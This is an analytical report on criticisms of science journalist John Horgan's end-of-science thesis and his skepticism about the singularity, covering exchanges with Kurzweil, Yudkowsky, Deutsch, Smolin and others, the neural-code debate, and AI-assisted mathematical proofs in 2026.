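# Criticisms of John Horgan's Skepticism about AI and the Singularity, and His Replies

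## What Horgan claims about science, the brain and the singularity

John Horgan (born 1953) is an American science journalist. For three decades he has argued that scientists have already made their deepest discoveries and that nobody understands how a brain produces a mind. He also holds that people who expect machines to transform or replace humanity within a few decades are relying on faith more than prediction. They expect a singularity, a period when machine intelligence, or human intelligence boosted by machines, passes the ordinary human level and change becomes too fast to foresee. Inventors, neuroscientists and writers on the risks of AI have disagreed with him. Some answered him by name, in print or on stage, while others made general arguments about AI that bear on his without mentioning him.

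Horgan worked in the 1980s for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, and then became a staff writer at Scientific American. There he interviewed many of the best-known physicists and biologists of the day, including Steven Weinberg, John Wheeler and Francis Crick, and turned the interviews into *The End of Science* (1996). In *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026), an interview with Flux, he says the magazine eventually fired him because of the book. He went freelance and wrote *The Undiscovered Mind*, on how the mind resists explanation. He returned to Scientific American from 2010 to 2020 to write a blog, *Cross-Check*, named after a dirty move in hockey, and has continued it on his own website since 2023. He teaches science writing at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. He describes his living as "whacking experts" and claims no expertise in AI, neuroscience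 or anything else.

### How a believer came to doubt

Horgan believed optimistic predictions about AI before he became a skeptic. In his column *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* (4 December 2020), he recalls editing an article for a 1984 special issue of IEEE Spectrum in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. Hardware and software were improving quickly, a flexible all-purpose machine intelligence seemed to him only a matter of time, and he saw no reason to doubt authorities like Marvin Minsky.

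Minsky ran the AI laboratory at MIT. According to American Heritage (2001), he announced in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, promised machines able to do any human work by 1985, one year after Horgan's special issue. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. An "AI winter", in which enthusiasm and funding dried up, began soon after the 1984 issue. When Horgan tracked Hayes-Roth down in 1998 and asked about the old predictions, Hayes-Roth laughed and told him he had a mean streak. He then conceded the point, explaining that programmers cannot easily adapt an algorithm built for one specialized task, such as chess, to another.

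In most of his 2020 column, Horgan reports on the AI industry at the time. In January, a team at Google Health claimed that its program outperformed humans at diagnosing breast cancer. In October, a group under the genomics researcher Benjamin Haibe-Kains objected that the team had left out the details and code needed to give the claim scientific value. According to one review, only 15 percent of AI studies shared their code. The analyst Jeffrey Funk looked at 40 AI start-ups and thought many of them were far less valuable to society than the hype suggested. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, complained that machines still learned narrowly and needed more data than people do. Erik Larson, an AI veteran with a forthcoming book, argued that success at narrow tasks does not bring general intelligence closer.

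Horgan went from this reporting to a much larger claim, that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence". He called it his guess and his hope. The reporting is decent evidence that companies and journalists oversold the AI of 2018 to 2020. It is hardly evidence for "never", since a disappointing start-up has no bearing on what engineers can build in fifty years. Horgan based "never" on a different claim, writing that the mind remains as mysterious as ever despite neuroscience, genetics and AI itself.

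His estimate of AI's importance has since changed a good deal. In *An AI-Hater Tries to Learn the Math That Underlies AI* (2026), a column of 24 June, he called the explosion of AI the biggest science story of his career. A month later, in *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It* (2026), he granted that AI is cool and can be useful. He does not take back his "never" in either column.

### Four things that share a name

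The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point past which the known laws no longer hold. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, applied it to AI in a 1993 lecture at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Maisonneuve (2010) quotes his forecast that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Such an AI, far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, is now usually called a superintelligence.

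One proposed route to the singularity is an intelligence explosion, a term from the mathematician I. J. Good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explained the idea to Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a 2016 interview. Suppose an AI improves itself by some amount *d*, and the improved AI can then find a further gain of *k* times *d*. If the same factor applies in every round, the total gain is *d*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …). If *k* is one half, the gains shrink and the total never passes 2*d*. If *k* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and the AI's ability climbs steeply for as long as *k* stays above 1. Nobody knows the value of *k*, or whether it would stay constant.

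Vinge's forecast leaves open how anyone would reach superhuman intelligence, and at least four different answers have gone under the name of the singularity.

Merging means joining brains to machines, first with chips that sharpen memory and perception and later far more extensively. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and entrepreneur who has done most to popularize the singularity, predicts this version of it. He expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). By 2045, he expects merging with AI to increase human intelligence a billionfold.

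Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer, where it might live on indefinitely. The copy has to preserve whatever makes that person who they are.

Engineers would create brain-based AI by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how it operates in enough detail to build a machine on the same principles. The result would be a new mind rather than a copy of a particular person's.

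Engineered AI is based little, if at all, on the brain. Programmers use whatever methods produce intelligent behavior, much as aircraft designers achieved flight without copying birds. Yudkowsky makes this comparison, and engineered AI is the version he takes seriously. He thinks merging humans with machines is unlikely to produce the first superhuman intelligence, and he does not expect neuroscience to supply the first strong AI's algorithms. He has stopped using the word "singularity" because it covers too many incompatible ideas.

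Horgan has tended to treat the various predictions about the singularity as one creed. In *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American column of June 2010, he listed genetic enhancement, cyborgs, wholly synthetic robots and digitized psyches, and wrote that all of these predictions entail superintelligence and immortality. That was wrong. Two years earlier, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to a special issue of IEEE Spectrum to which Horgan contributed, had pointed out that some versions don't include immortality. Vinge's forecast that the human era will end doesn't promise it either. The difference matters because a strong objection to uploading may not apply to engineered AI at all.

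### Three arguments

Horgan has made three separate arguments, at different times and against different opponents. He has never set them out as numbered steps, so this report reconstructs them from his statements.

The end-of-science thesis is the oldest. It concerns pure science, Horgan's term for research that seeks understanding for its own sake, as opposed to applied science, which seeks useful results. It also needs his term "ironic science", for speculation such as string theory that no experiment can confirm. As he restated it to Flux, the argument runs:

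1. Researchers have already drawn a broadly correct map of reality, with the Big Bang, evolution by natural selection, the double helix, relativity and quantum mechanics on it.
2. A map this successful is hard to improve in any dramatic way, so later researchers will mostly fill in details and find applications.
3. Cognitive, physical, economic and political limits keep scientists from answering the great questions that remain: where the universe came from, how life began, how matter produces consciousness.
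4. Theorists who press on beyond the reach of experiment produce ironic science, which may inspire awe but does not converge on the truth.
5. Pure science will therefore bring no more discoveries as fundamental as those already on the map.

Horgan built much of this thesis from the words of scientists who were themselves announcing final theories, and he thinks this is one reason it made them so angry. He set applied science aside as too hard to predict, so the thesis does not by itself rule out a superintelligent machine. The book ends by imagining one that becomes more baffled by its own existence as it grows more intelligent.

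His argument from the neural code bears on AI more directly. The neural code is the set of rules, still unknown, by which activity in brain cells gives rise to perceptions, memories and thoughts. In *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, a column of March 2016 that updates an essay from 2008, Horgan reasons roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can merge minds with machines, or upload them, without first cracking the neural code.
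2. Neuroscientists have many candidates for the code, all with serious flaws, and no agreed theory.
3. The code may well have no simple universal form, since it seems to vary between species and between senses, and each brain changes constantly with its owner's history.
4. Merging and uploading are therefore not a few decades away, as enthusiasts suppose.

He has not always been so pessimistic about the second and third steps. In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem* (2008), a short piece for the website Edge published the same year as the original essay, he said he was "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack the code within the next few decades.

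Horgan's original conclusion is about merging and uploading. In 2020 he extended it to engineered AI, writing that machines would never match human intelligence. This extension requires a further premise, that no one can build an intelligence equal to ours without first understanding ours. He does not argue for that premise in the 2020 column, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

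His last argument is about the believers. Horgan admits to feeling the pull himself. At 62, with grey hair and a bad knee, part of him wanted very much to think the singularity was near. The reasoning is this:

1. Singularity enthusiasts promise what religions have promised, an escape from death and from the limits of the body.
2. Their promises run far ahead of anything now happening in the relevant sciences.
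3. A yearning for transcendence, natural enough in people who face death and frightening collective problems, accounts for the belief.
4. Engineers and scientists ought to be working on those problems, among them war, poverty, disease and climate change.
5. The singularity is therefore "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and devotion to it is an escape from work that matters.

The charge of escapism depends heavily on step 2. A forecast can be both comforting and correct, so the singularity's likeness to religion counts against it only if there are independent reasons to think the forecast is bad. Horgan's reasons come mainly from his argument about the neural code. If that argument fails against some version of the singularity, the charge of escapism is much weaker against that version too.

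### The exchanges, 1996 to 2026

*The End of Science* set off the first round of criticism in 1996, mostly from physicists and biologists. AI became a main subject in June 2008, when IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the singularity and printed Horgan's essay *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), on how far neuroscientists are from explaining the mind. The essay already called the singularity a religious idea, in a passage quoted in The Dish's blog post *The Singularity* (2008) on 7 June. Other contributors to the issue agreed that little was known about consciousness but did not share his conclusion. The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008), who specialize in consciousness, expected people to create it artificially eventually, though perhaps not in the way popular scenarios describe.

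Later that year, Horgan debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people interested in the idea, and interviewed Yudkowsky on the video site Bloggingheads.tv. Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thinks superhuman AI is likely, and that it will be deadly unless people do difficult work beforehand. The interview went badly, and Horgan later said this was because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

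Horgan's 2009 essay "Science Cult" dismissed Kurzweil's ideas as science-fiction fantasies. In Scientific American, fellow science writer Carl Zimmer called the essay devastating, then went to a gathering of enthusiasts to judge for himself. Horgan's "Singularity Schtick", published in June 2010, disputed Kurzweil's claim that the brain is simple enough to reverse-engineer. It also questioned whether Kurzweil still believed his forecasts or was repeating them to sell books and health supplements.

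Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky again in 2016, in writing. This time he asked Yudkowsky why Horgan was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts about the world by psychoanalyzing the people who believe in them. Horgan's column on the neural code followed soon afterwards, and his column on AI hype appeared in December 2020.

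Horgan has written regularly about AI in *Cross-Check* since 2023, and the companies that sell it have become one of his main targets. He published "How AI Moguls Are Like Mobsters" and "Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype" in 2023, along with "My Doubts about The End of Science". He published "The Singularity Cult" in October 2025 and "I Hate AI!" in March 2026. That summer he began teaching himself the mathematics of machine learning from a book, and refused to consult a chatbot about it. In July 2026 he still dismissed the idea of superintelligent robots destroying humanity as science fiction. He saw a danger that rich and powerful people would use AI to become richer and more powerful, regardless of the harm to everyone else.

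## Has later progress refuted the end-of-science thesis?

In November 1996, five months after *The End of Science* came out, an audience member at the New York Academy of Sciences asked a panel of eminent scientists what they thought of it. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould called the thesis ridiculous. Edward Witten, the leading string theorist, predicted that the next 35 years would be among the greatest in theoretical physics, a period that still has almost five years left. Horgan, who was there, recounts the exchange in his 2015 column *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?*, where he answers "Hell no" to his own question about whether he takes anything back.

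### Is the map finished?

The objection Horgan hears most is that physicists around 1900 also thought they were nearly done, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997), an essay for Edge, he replies that the story is false, since physicists of the time were still arguing about whether atoms exist. He adds that a few centuries of rapid progress are a poor reason to expect it to continue forever. He is right about that, but his reply only rebuts an objection and gives no reason to think the great discoveries have already stopped.

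In *The Edge of the Coffee Table* (1998), an email exchange that grew out of the Edge debate, the physicist David Wiltshire proposed listing what is still unsolved instead of starting from 1900. Gravity was high on his list because Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose had proved that general relativity breaks down under physically reasonable conditions, so physicists know that one of the great theories on Horgan's map is incomplete. Wiltshire also brought up Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers once took this for a detail and looked for an unseen planet, Vulcan, but the explanation turned out to be curved space. If nobody can tell beforehand which gaps are details, Horgan's premise that later researchers will mostly fill in details is a guess.

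Lee Smolin, who works on quantum theories of gravity, had made a similar case on Edge. Horgan's 2014 column *End-of-Science Meme Infects Edge Website! Again!* quotes him as saying that science's picture of the world was full of holes and inconsistencies. John Maddox, a former editor of Nature, devoted a book to open questions, *What Remains to Be Discovered* (1998). But a list of open questions doesn't show that anyone can answer them. Horgan usually replies that the questions scientists can answer mostly concern details, while many of the deep ones are out of reach.

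David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, criticizes Horgan's book in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and gives a reason to think science's deep problems are within reach. He argues, roughly, that people make progress by proposing explanations, testing and criticizing them, and replacing them with better ones. In his view, all knowledge is fallible, so there is always something to improve. Minds and ideas also need explanations of their own, which nobody can derive directly from the behavior of atoms. Deutsch concludes that inquiry has no natural end and that the main threat to it is the belief that someone has already found the final answer. He expects people to unify physics, solve the mind-body problem and even overcome death in this way.

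Horgan reprinted his 2011 review of the book, slightly edited, as *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* (2025). He admits that he often agreed with Deutsch, or at least hoped Deutsch was right, but he answers that physics has stalled for mundane reasons. Taxpayers won't pay for accelerators large enough to test new theories, and theorists without data have turned to speculation. The two men are partly addressing different questions, since inquiry might have no built-in end and still run out of money. Deutsch's argument also leaves open how large the improvements will be. Like the gains of a self-improving AI when *k* is below 1, they could continue forever and add up to very little, in which case Horgan's thesis would still hold.

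Horgan himself has raised one of the more damaging doubts about his map. In *My Doubts about The End of Science* (2023), he reports that studying the mathematics of quantum mechanics made him question whether the map is accurate. Experts cannot agree on what the theory implies about matter, space or time, and physics began to look to him like a house of cards, ripe for revolution. Perhaps, he thought, the great theories are only devices for predicting experiments. If so, he loses his reason for expecting the map to last, which is that it is true. By May 2026 he had returned to his old position. In *Ultracrepidarianism and The End of Science* (2026), he wrote that evolution, the big bang and the atomic theory persist because they are true, and that people can discover them only once. He doesn't say there what became of his doubts.

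### Five discoveries

Whether a new discovery counts against Horgan depends on what he means by "fundamental". He conceded in 1997 that the book should have defined the word, and wrote that a fact or theory is fundamental in proportion to how broadly it applies in space and time. By this definition, quantum mechanics and general relativity rank highest, and biology ranks lower because, as far as anyone knows, it applies to only one planet.

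Cosmic acceleration is the hardest case for Horgan. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, from an unknown cause that physicists call dark energy. The biologist Jerry Coyne cites dark energy against Horgan in *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against “consilience”* (2021), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, but expects the reply that it isn't fundamental. It's hard to see how that reply could work, because the acceleration is a fact about the whole universe and Horgan's own definition covers facts as well as theories. In *The Final Frontier*, an essay from 2006, Horgan called the acceleration by far the most exciting advance of the decade in physics and cosmology, but said it had led to no theoretical breakthrough. In 2015 he granted that it comes closest to contradicting him. In effect, he treats it as an addition to the big bang picture,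 and he does so by asking for a new theory, which his definition doesn't require.

The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 doesn't challenge Horgan's thesis, because it confirmed a theory physicists already had. They had predicted the particle in the 1960s. Before the discovery, Horgan wrote in *Could Nobel Prize for “God Particle” Be Last Gasp for Particle Physics?* that the search for a unified theory looked like a dead end whether or not physicists found the particle.

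Gravitational waves, ripples in space that general relativity predicts, are a similar case. Detectors in the United States first picked them up in 2015, from two merging black holes. In a column listed in *Meta-Post*, Horgan asked whether the claim was true and worth the cost. By his standard, the discovery extends Einstein's theory. But Wiltshire's hopes rested on later detectors in space, which could pick up waves from a time when the universe was still opaque to light, and so test ideas about its origin that Horgan calls untestable. Wiltshire expected to wait 30 or 40 years from 1998. The first of these detectors, LISA, has not yet launched.

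Gene editing and protein-structure prediction are applied science under Horgan's scheme. The gene-editing tool CRISPR lets researchers cut DNA at a place they choose. British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for sickle-cell disease, in 2023. AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. No title in Horgan's list of *Cross-Check* columns names either of them, but the Edge essay shows how he would classify them. CRISPR applies what biologists had already learned about DNA. Horgan wrote that computer models at some point drift from science into engineering, where all that matters is whether they work. AlphaFold fits that description well, since its predictions are often accurate but it offers no new theory of why proteins fold the way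 they do.

His forecasts about applied science have held up less well. In 2006 he warned that researchers had run more than 350 gene therapy trials without one unqualified success. Researchers have since developed gene therapies that work.

Reviewers complained early on that this kind of sorting makes the thesis impossible to test, and so a piece of ironic science itself. Horgan replied that any prediction about human culture is an educated guess. In the 2006 essay, he also named results that would prove him wrong, such as an elegant solution to the neural code and confirmation of extra dimensions. The thesis can therefore be tested, but it's very unclear how it applies to smaller discoveries. His list of discoveries that nobody will top includes the double helix, yet he wrote in the Edge essay that it merely revealed how heredity works at the molecular level and forced no significant revision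 of evolutionary theory. If someone made a new discovery as big as the double helix, Horgan could decide afterwards whether it refuted him, as the list implies, or was only a detail, as the essay implies.

### The deep mysteries, and a bet about strings

Horgan argues that nobody will explain the origin of life or of the universe, partly because nobody can work out how probable either was from a single example. The argument is stronger for the universe than for life, because a space probe might find a second example of life. Horgan replied to this point in 1997 that microbes on Mars might share an origin with those on Earth. That reply wouldn't apply to microbes whose chemistry was plainly unrelated to ours.

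Horgan softened his position on consciousness and later hardened it again. In 1998 he told Wiltshire that the most legitimate objection to his book was that the science of the mind could have a long and glorious future. In 2026 he told Flux that the field had gone backwards, with theories multiplying where he had once expected them to converge. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics who coined the word "Horganism" for the belief that science is ending, thought Horgan was afraid that researchers might find something. Whether or not that is true, it has no bearing on what they will find. Thirty years without an agreed theory is what Horgan predicted, but it is also what one would expect if the problem is merely very hard.

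Horgan's claim that theorists would turn to ironic science has held up better, and he bet on part of it. In 2002 he wagered the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory of all the forces of nature. Each put up $1,000, with the total to go to a charity of the winner's choice. *String Theory Does Not Win a Nobel, and I Win a Bet* reprints both men's arguments. Horgan pointed out that the Nobel judges insist on experimental proof, and that probing strings directly would take an accelerator 1,000 light years around. Kaku answered that physics is mostly done indirectly. He suggested that signs of strings might appear as new particles at the Large Hadron Collider or as small departures from Einstein's theory in gravitational waves. He added that someone could also solve the theory mathematically, use it to calculate the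 properties of electrons and protons, and compare the results with known values.

In October 2019, the last Nobel Prize in Physics before the bet's deadline went to James Peebles, Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz for work on cosmology and distant planets. The Long Now Foundation, which runs such bets, declared Horgan the winner in *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020), and $2,000 went to the Nature Conservancy. Peebles had sat on the 1996 panel, where he said he saw no end to research in his field.

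Horgan had chosen a clear question and won his bet against an expert. The result supports what he said about string theory, but 18 years is weak evidence for "never". Smolin, who had nearly taken Kaku's side of the bet, objected to using the Nobel Prize as the measure. He also pointed out that observations of gamma-ray bursts and other high-energy events had since ruled out some models of quantum gravity. Experiments can therefore test some of what Horgan calls ironic science.

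Smolin had gone further in the 1998 exchange, saying that a neutron star with twice the mass of the sun would refute his own speculation that universes reproduce through black holes. Astronomers have since measured several neutron stars of about that mass. A theory that an observation can refute is not ironic science, however wild it sounds. In *Krauss on Horgan* (2016), the physicist Lawrence Krauss defends the multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of many, on similar grounds. He argues that physicists might test one version by detecting gravitational waves from inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe.

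Even so, Smolin conceded that some of his colleagues had enjoyed speculating without fear of a test. In 2014 Horgan could also cite Paul Steinhardt, one of the inventors of inflation, who complained that inflation and string theory had each become a "theory of anything". Some physicists thus accept much of Horgan's diagnosis of their field, but they hope for better theories and he doesn't expect any.

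### Measuring the slowdown

In his column of 26 February 2026, *Epstein and The End of "Pure" Science*, Horgan also cites a study that found a 15-fold increase in words such as "novel" and "unprecedented" in biomedical papers between 1974 and 2014. This fits his prediction that scientists would hype their work more, although half the period had passed before he made the prediction.

His main exhibit is a study of "disruptiveness" that appeared in Nature in January 2023. A team led by the sociologist Russell Funk analyzed 45 million papers, according to Physics World's *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study*, as well as millions of patents. The reasoning, as a Nature news story reposted by Portside explains it, is that after a truly disruptive paper, researchers cite that paper and stop citing the older work it drew on. For each paper, the team looked at later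 papers and counted:

- *i*, the number that cite the paper but none of its references
- *j*, the number that cite both the paper and its references
- *k*, the number that cite only the references

The index is (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*), which runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the paper (*i*), two cite both it and its references (*j*), and two cite only its references (*k*), the paper scores 0.4. Mind Matters (2023) reports that the average fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 78 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

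The index may not measure what Horgan cares about. The journalist William Broad noted in WNYC Studios' *A Scientific Devolution* that a technique for inserting genes into human cells scores higher than Watson and Crick's double helix. The messenger RNA vaccines against Covid count as consolidating earlier work, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Analysis of millions of papers and patents*. A researcher in the Star Tribune suggested that revolutions now happen gradually, spread over many papers. A bigger problem for Horgan is that his thesis is about the very best discoveries, while the study's headline figure is an average. Journals publish far more papers than they did in 1945, so the average can fall sharply even if great papers appear as often as ever. Funk's team found that the yearly number of highly disruptive papers had stayed nearly constant.

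Missing data can also distort the scores. If a database has lost a paper's list of references, *j* and *k* are both zero, and the paper scores the maximum of 1 once anyone cites it. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that such entries account for the decline, because their share shrinks over time. When they checked the original documents, most did contain references. Funk's team replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains without those entries. Until that dispute is settled, the 90 percent figure is unreliable evidence for either side of the end-of-science debate.

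### AI and the proofs of 2026

In the same February column, Horgan asks whether AI demolishes his thesis. He admits that he didn't foresee ChatGPT or how quickly the public would take to it. But he doubts that AI will lead to scientific breakthroughs, such as cures for cancer and schizophrenia or answers to the cosmic mysteries. He thinks it is making science worse, because researchers use it to churn out poor papers ("AI slop") when many published findings are already unreliable. He then cites his students' reliance on AI for almost everything. That is a reason to worry about students, but it is weak evidence of what a research group can do with the same tools.

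Within nine months, AI had solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. As OpenAI reported in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). No title in Horgan's list of columns through November mentions the proofs, so one has to infer from his earlier statements how he would classify them.

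Those statements exclude mathematics from the thesis. At the 1996 panel, Horgan had just explained that literature is potentially infinite because it rests on imagination, while science faces physical limits, when he asked whether science was an infinite process "like literature or even mathematics". On these terms, the Riemann proof does not refute him, just as a great novel would not. He drew this distinction thirty years before the proof, so he did not invent it in response.

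Horgan has written separately about mathematics, though. By his own summary, his 1993 article "The Death of Proof" proposed that the growing complexity of mathematics and mathematicians' reliance on computers were making traditional proofs obsolete. He returned to the subject in "Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?" (July 2023) and "The 'Horgan Surface' and 'The Death of Proof'" (July 2024). Alpöge's proof at first looks like what he foresaw, since no one could read through its 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

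A proof in Lean is still a chain of steps from axioms to conclusion, and Lean checks it more strictly than people do by hand. Lean's community certified this proof the next day, in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Four days after that came a version of 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Horgan was right that computers would take over much of the work, but proof itself has not declined.

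The proofs weaken his February forecast more than his thesis. Even if mathematics isn't science in his sense, AI has now done original work on problems that the best specialists had failed to solve, in one case for more than 160 years. A proof that a computer has checked line by line is also nothing like slop. Medicine is harder to automate, because no program can certify a cure for cancer without trials on patients. Horgan's doubt about medicine could still prove right, but he now needs a better argument for it.

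New mathematics may also advance physics. Wiltshire pointed out in 1998 that Einstein could not have reached general relativity without the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had worked out in the 19th century. Kaku thought string theory was stuck because nobody had yet invented the mathematics to solve it. If AI supplied that mathematics, physicists could check the theory against particles they have already measured, without an accelerator 1,000 light years around. Horgan wrote in 2006 that physics needs new empirical findings, not new mathematics. That doesn't answer Kaku's proposal, which relies on data physicists already have, though nobody has carried it out yet.

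Members of a Harvard philosophy salon put a similar possibility to Horgan in 2021, suggesting that AI running on quantum computers might unify physics and explain how matter makes minds. By his own account, he answered with the baffled machine at the end of his book. That reply addresses only the mystery of why anything exists, not the others on his list. He has since become more hopeful about quantum computing. In *The End of Physics?* (2025), he told the physicists at his own institute that it might restore the old back-and-forth between theory and experiment and pull physics out of its stagnation. He told Flux in 2026 that he takes quantum computing more seriously than today's AI, and allowed that this might be irrational.

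## Does AI depend on understanding the brain's neural code?

Horgan's case against the singularity rests mainly on the brain. He made it most fully in *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) and in the 2016 column that updates it. He starts from a calculation popular with singularity enthusiasts. A human brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons, joined by roughly a quadrillion synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another. The signals are brief electrical pulses called spikes. If each synapse handles 10 spikes a second, and each spike equals one computer operation, the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. Enthusiasts concluded that computers would surpass people soon after passing that speed.

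Horgan accepted in 2008 that supercomputers would exceed the brain's estimated processing speed within a decade, and, as he noted, some had by 2016. They still could not think better than people, which supports his view that speed alone doesn't make a mind. He also doubted the estimate, citing the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspects that brains process information through genes and hormones as well as spikes. If so, the true figure could be many orders of magnitude higher.

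### Too many codes

Horgan thinks the real obstacle is the unsolved neural code. Neuroscientists have proposed several candidates, the oldest of which is the rate code. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian isolated sensory neurons from frogs and eels and found that a stronger stimulus made them fire faster, up to about 200 spikes a second.

A rate code uses only the number of spikes, while a temporal code also uses their timing, so the same cell can carry much more information. A neuron that either fires or stays silent at each of six moments can send seven possible messages with a rate code, from no spikes to six, and 2⁶, or 64, with a temporal code. Horgan gives the example of the sequences 010101 and 100011, which have the same meaning in a rate code because each contains three spikes.

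Horgan adds that some neuroscientists suspect temporal codes predominate in regions that handle higher functions such as decision-making. Derek James called this misleading in *IEEE on The Singularity*, a post about the 2008 essay on the blog Thinking as Hobby. A barn owl locates a sound by the tiny difference between the times at which neurons fire for each ear. Researchers understand that system well, so they have deciphered at least one small piece of the code without a general theory.

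Other candidates involve many cells at once. Gerald Edelman proposed that large groups of neurons compete to match what the eyes take in, until the brain settles on "dog" over "cat" or "weasel". Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1990 that neurons firing together 40 times a second play a key part in consciousness. The "grandmother cell", at the other extreme, is a single neuron devoted to one person or thing. The idea began as a joke, but the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried, working with Koch and others, found cells in epileptic patients that come close to fitting that description. In *Machine Learning and the Platonic Ideal of Rocky* (2026), Horgan recalls watching one of these patients in 2005, a student named Danny, who had a cell that fired only when he saw Sylvester Stallone as the boxer Rocky.

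Koch doubts that the brain uses a single code. The sounds of speech change within a fraction of a second while smells linger, so hearing and smell probably need different codes. Rose argues that each person's brain is unique and always changing. He imagines a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus. He says scientists still couldn't tell from the recording what he was feeling, because his response depends on his whole past, including the day in childhood when a bus almost ran him over. Horgan infers that nobody can extract a psyche from a brain and move it to another medium.

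James replied that brains must follow regular principles of some kind, since otherwise they would work at random or be hopelessly complicated. That is surely true, but Horgan can accept it, because a system can follow regular principles and still be unpredictable, as the weather is a year ahead.

### Copying a mind and building one

Rose's thought experiment is about reading a mind, whereas uploading means copying one, and people can copy a book in a language they don't know. An exact enough copy of Rose's brain would include whatever traces the childhood bus had left, even if nobody could find them. Horgan's argument still has force against uploading because anyone copying a brain has to know which features to record. If Rose is right about genes and hormones, a map of neurons and synapses leaves out much of what matters.

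The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard this is. Koch and Tononi (2008) point out in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* that scientists mapped its 302 neurons and roughly 6,000 chemical synapses in 1986, but still had no working model of its nervous system more than two decades later. A human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons, and the strengths of its connections change constantly.

The argument is weaker against merging. Engineers with no general theory of the neural code have already designed implants that restore some hearing to deaf people. In a passage that Thinking as a Hobby quotes, Horgan mentions evidence from such devices that brains devise new codes in response to new experiences. He treats this as a problem for anyone trying to decode the brain, but it helps anyone fitting an implant, because the brain does part of the translating. Modest kinds of merging can therefore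 go ahead without the code, though none of this makes Kurzweil's billionfold increase in intelligence likely.

People building brain-based AI need to know less about the brain than people trying to upload minds, because they can ignore individual memories and look for general principles, if there are any. Horgan's argument against engineered AI still depends on the extra premise that nobody can match human intelligence without first understanding it. He offered a little evidence for this in 2008, reporting Marvin Minsky's admission that computers lacked a toddler's common sense and couldn't tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. The 2016 version omits that passage, and by then neural networks were learning to tell cats from dogs using labeled photographs.

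### Fifty million bytes

Kurzweil agreed that engineers would have to reverse-engineer the brain to build AI, but argued that this is easier than it looks. Answering Horgan and the other critics in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue, he complained that they had ignored a long chapter on their objections in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. His main point was that the genome contains the brain's design and is small.

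The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil says it compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that the brain's design is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears. Horgan's figures can yield the same ratio. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about five bytes, so a list of where a quadrillion synapses lead would fill 5 quadrillion bytes, 100 million times the size of the compressed genome.

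The genome doesn't contain that list. Kurzweil's explanation is that the brain repeats the same modules many times. In the cerebellum, a region that helps people learn skills such as catching a ball, a module of four types of neurons recurs about ten billion times, with some random variation. The cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

The biologist PZ Myers criticized this reasoning in 2010, arguing that a genome is not a blueprint of a brain. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had used the number to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers replied that the number fails even for that purpose, because a genome starts a process and later events keep adding information to it. Nobody can therefore infer a limit on the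 complexity of the result from the information at the start. He compared this to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and claiming to have measured all the software that runs on it. He added that cortical neurons of the same type look alike, but each has its own branches and connections, which the genome doesn't specify.

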